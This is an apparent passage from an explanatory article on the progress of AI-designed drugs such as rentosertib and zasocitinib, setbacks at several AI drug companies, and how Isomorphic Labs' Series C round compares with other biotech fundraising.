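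Insilico's rentosertib, a treatment for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is among the furthest ahead. Insilico used AI to choose the target and design the molecule, and began Phase 1 about 30 months after identifying the target. It then gave the drug or a placebo to 71 patients in China. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* reports that patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after treatment, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 less. The result is promising, but each of the four groups had fewer than twenty patients. Insilico has since started a Phase 3 trial in China.

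Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has got further, succeeding in Phase 3 in late 2025. Takeda paid $4 billion upfront for it in a deal announced in 2022. Its designers relied heavily on physics-based simulation, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. The price also matters to Isomorphic's shareholders, because it would take more than twelve sales at $4 billion each to add up to $50 billion.

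Several other well-known companies have had disappointing results. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists three:

- **Recursion** found limited benefit from REC-994, a treatment for a disease of the blood vessels in the brain, and restructured its pipeline.
- **Exscientia** took a cancer drug into patients but stopped after a competitor's data suggested that this kind of drug wouldn't work well enough.
- **BenevolentAI** cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug failed.

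None of these companies had IsoDDE, and Isomorphic can argue that its models are a generation ahead. But Exscientia's setback is hard to blame on poor molecular design, because the doubts were about the target. Isomorphic seems to recognise this problem, since it plans to spend some of the Series C money on studying the mechanisms of disease. That research may matter more to its chances of success than further improvements in predicting how molecules bind.

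### How the round compares with others

The Series C is far larger than any other biotech round, and most of its closest competitors raised less than a fifth as much.

| Company | Date | Size | Series C as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altos Labs | 2022 | $3 billion | 1.7 |
| Isomorphic Labs (Series B) | May 2026 | $2.1 billion | 2.4 |
| Xaira Therapeutics | 2024 | More than $1 billion | Less than 5 |
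| Earendil Labs | 2026 | $787 million | 6.4 |
| Chai Discovery | July 2026 | $400 million | 12.5 |
| Anew Labs | 2026 | $290 million | 17 |

Altos, which is trying to reverse the ageing of cells, also raised its record sum with no drug in trials, so a record round is better evidence of investors' hopes than of how close a company is to a medicine. Isomorphic has drug-company partners and published test results, which Altos lacked at the time, but investors have had four more years to see AI-designed drugs fail.

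Money is plentiful across the field. Drug-discovery start-ups have raised $23.2 billion in 2026, according to *Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C*, which cites Quartz. If that total includes both of Isomorphic's rounds this year, the company raised about 31% of it. By September, AI-enabled companies accounted for half of the year's ten largest biopharma venture rounds, according to Eluri. Chinese AI drug companies raised more than 15.7 billion yuan, a little over $2 billion, in the first nine months, over three times as much as in all of 2025. But the number of companies funded rose only from 38 to 44, so investors there are also paying much more for a few favourites.

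Earendil's backers include the drug company Sanofi and a fund that Pfizer helped to set up, and Anew's include Sino Biopharmaceutical. Isomorphic named no drug company among its investors, although it has four as partners. The partners may have had good reasons not to invest, such as wanting to work with Isomorphic's competitors too, or one of them may be among the unnamed investors. An investment by Novartis would be better evidence about the medicines than one by another technology fund, because Novartis has already seen in its own laboratories what IsoDDE can do.
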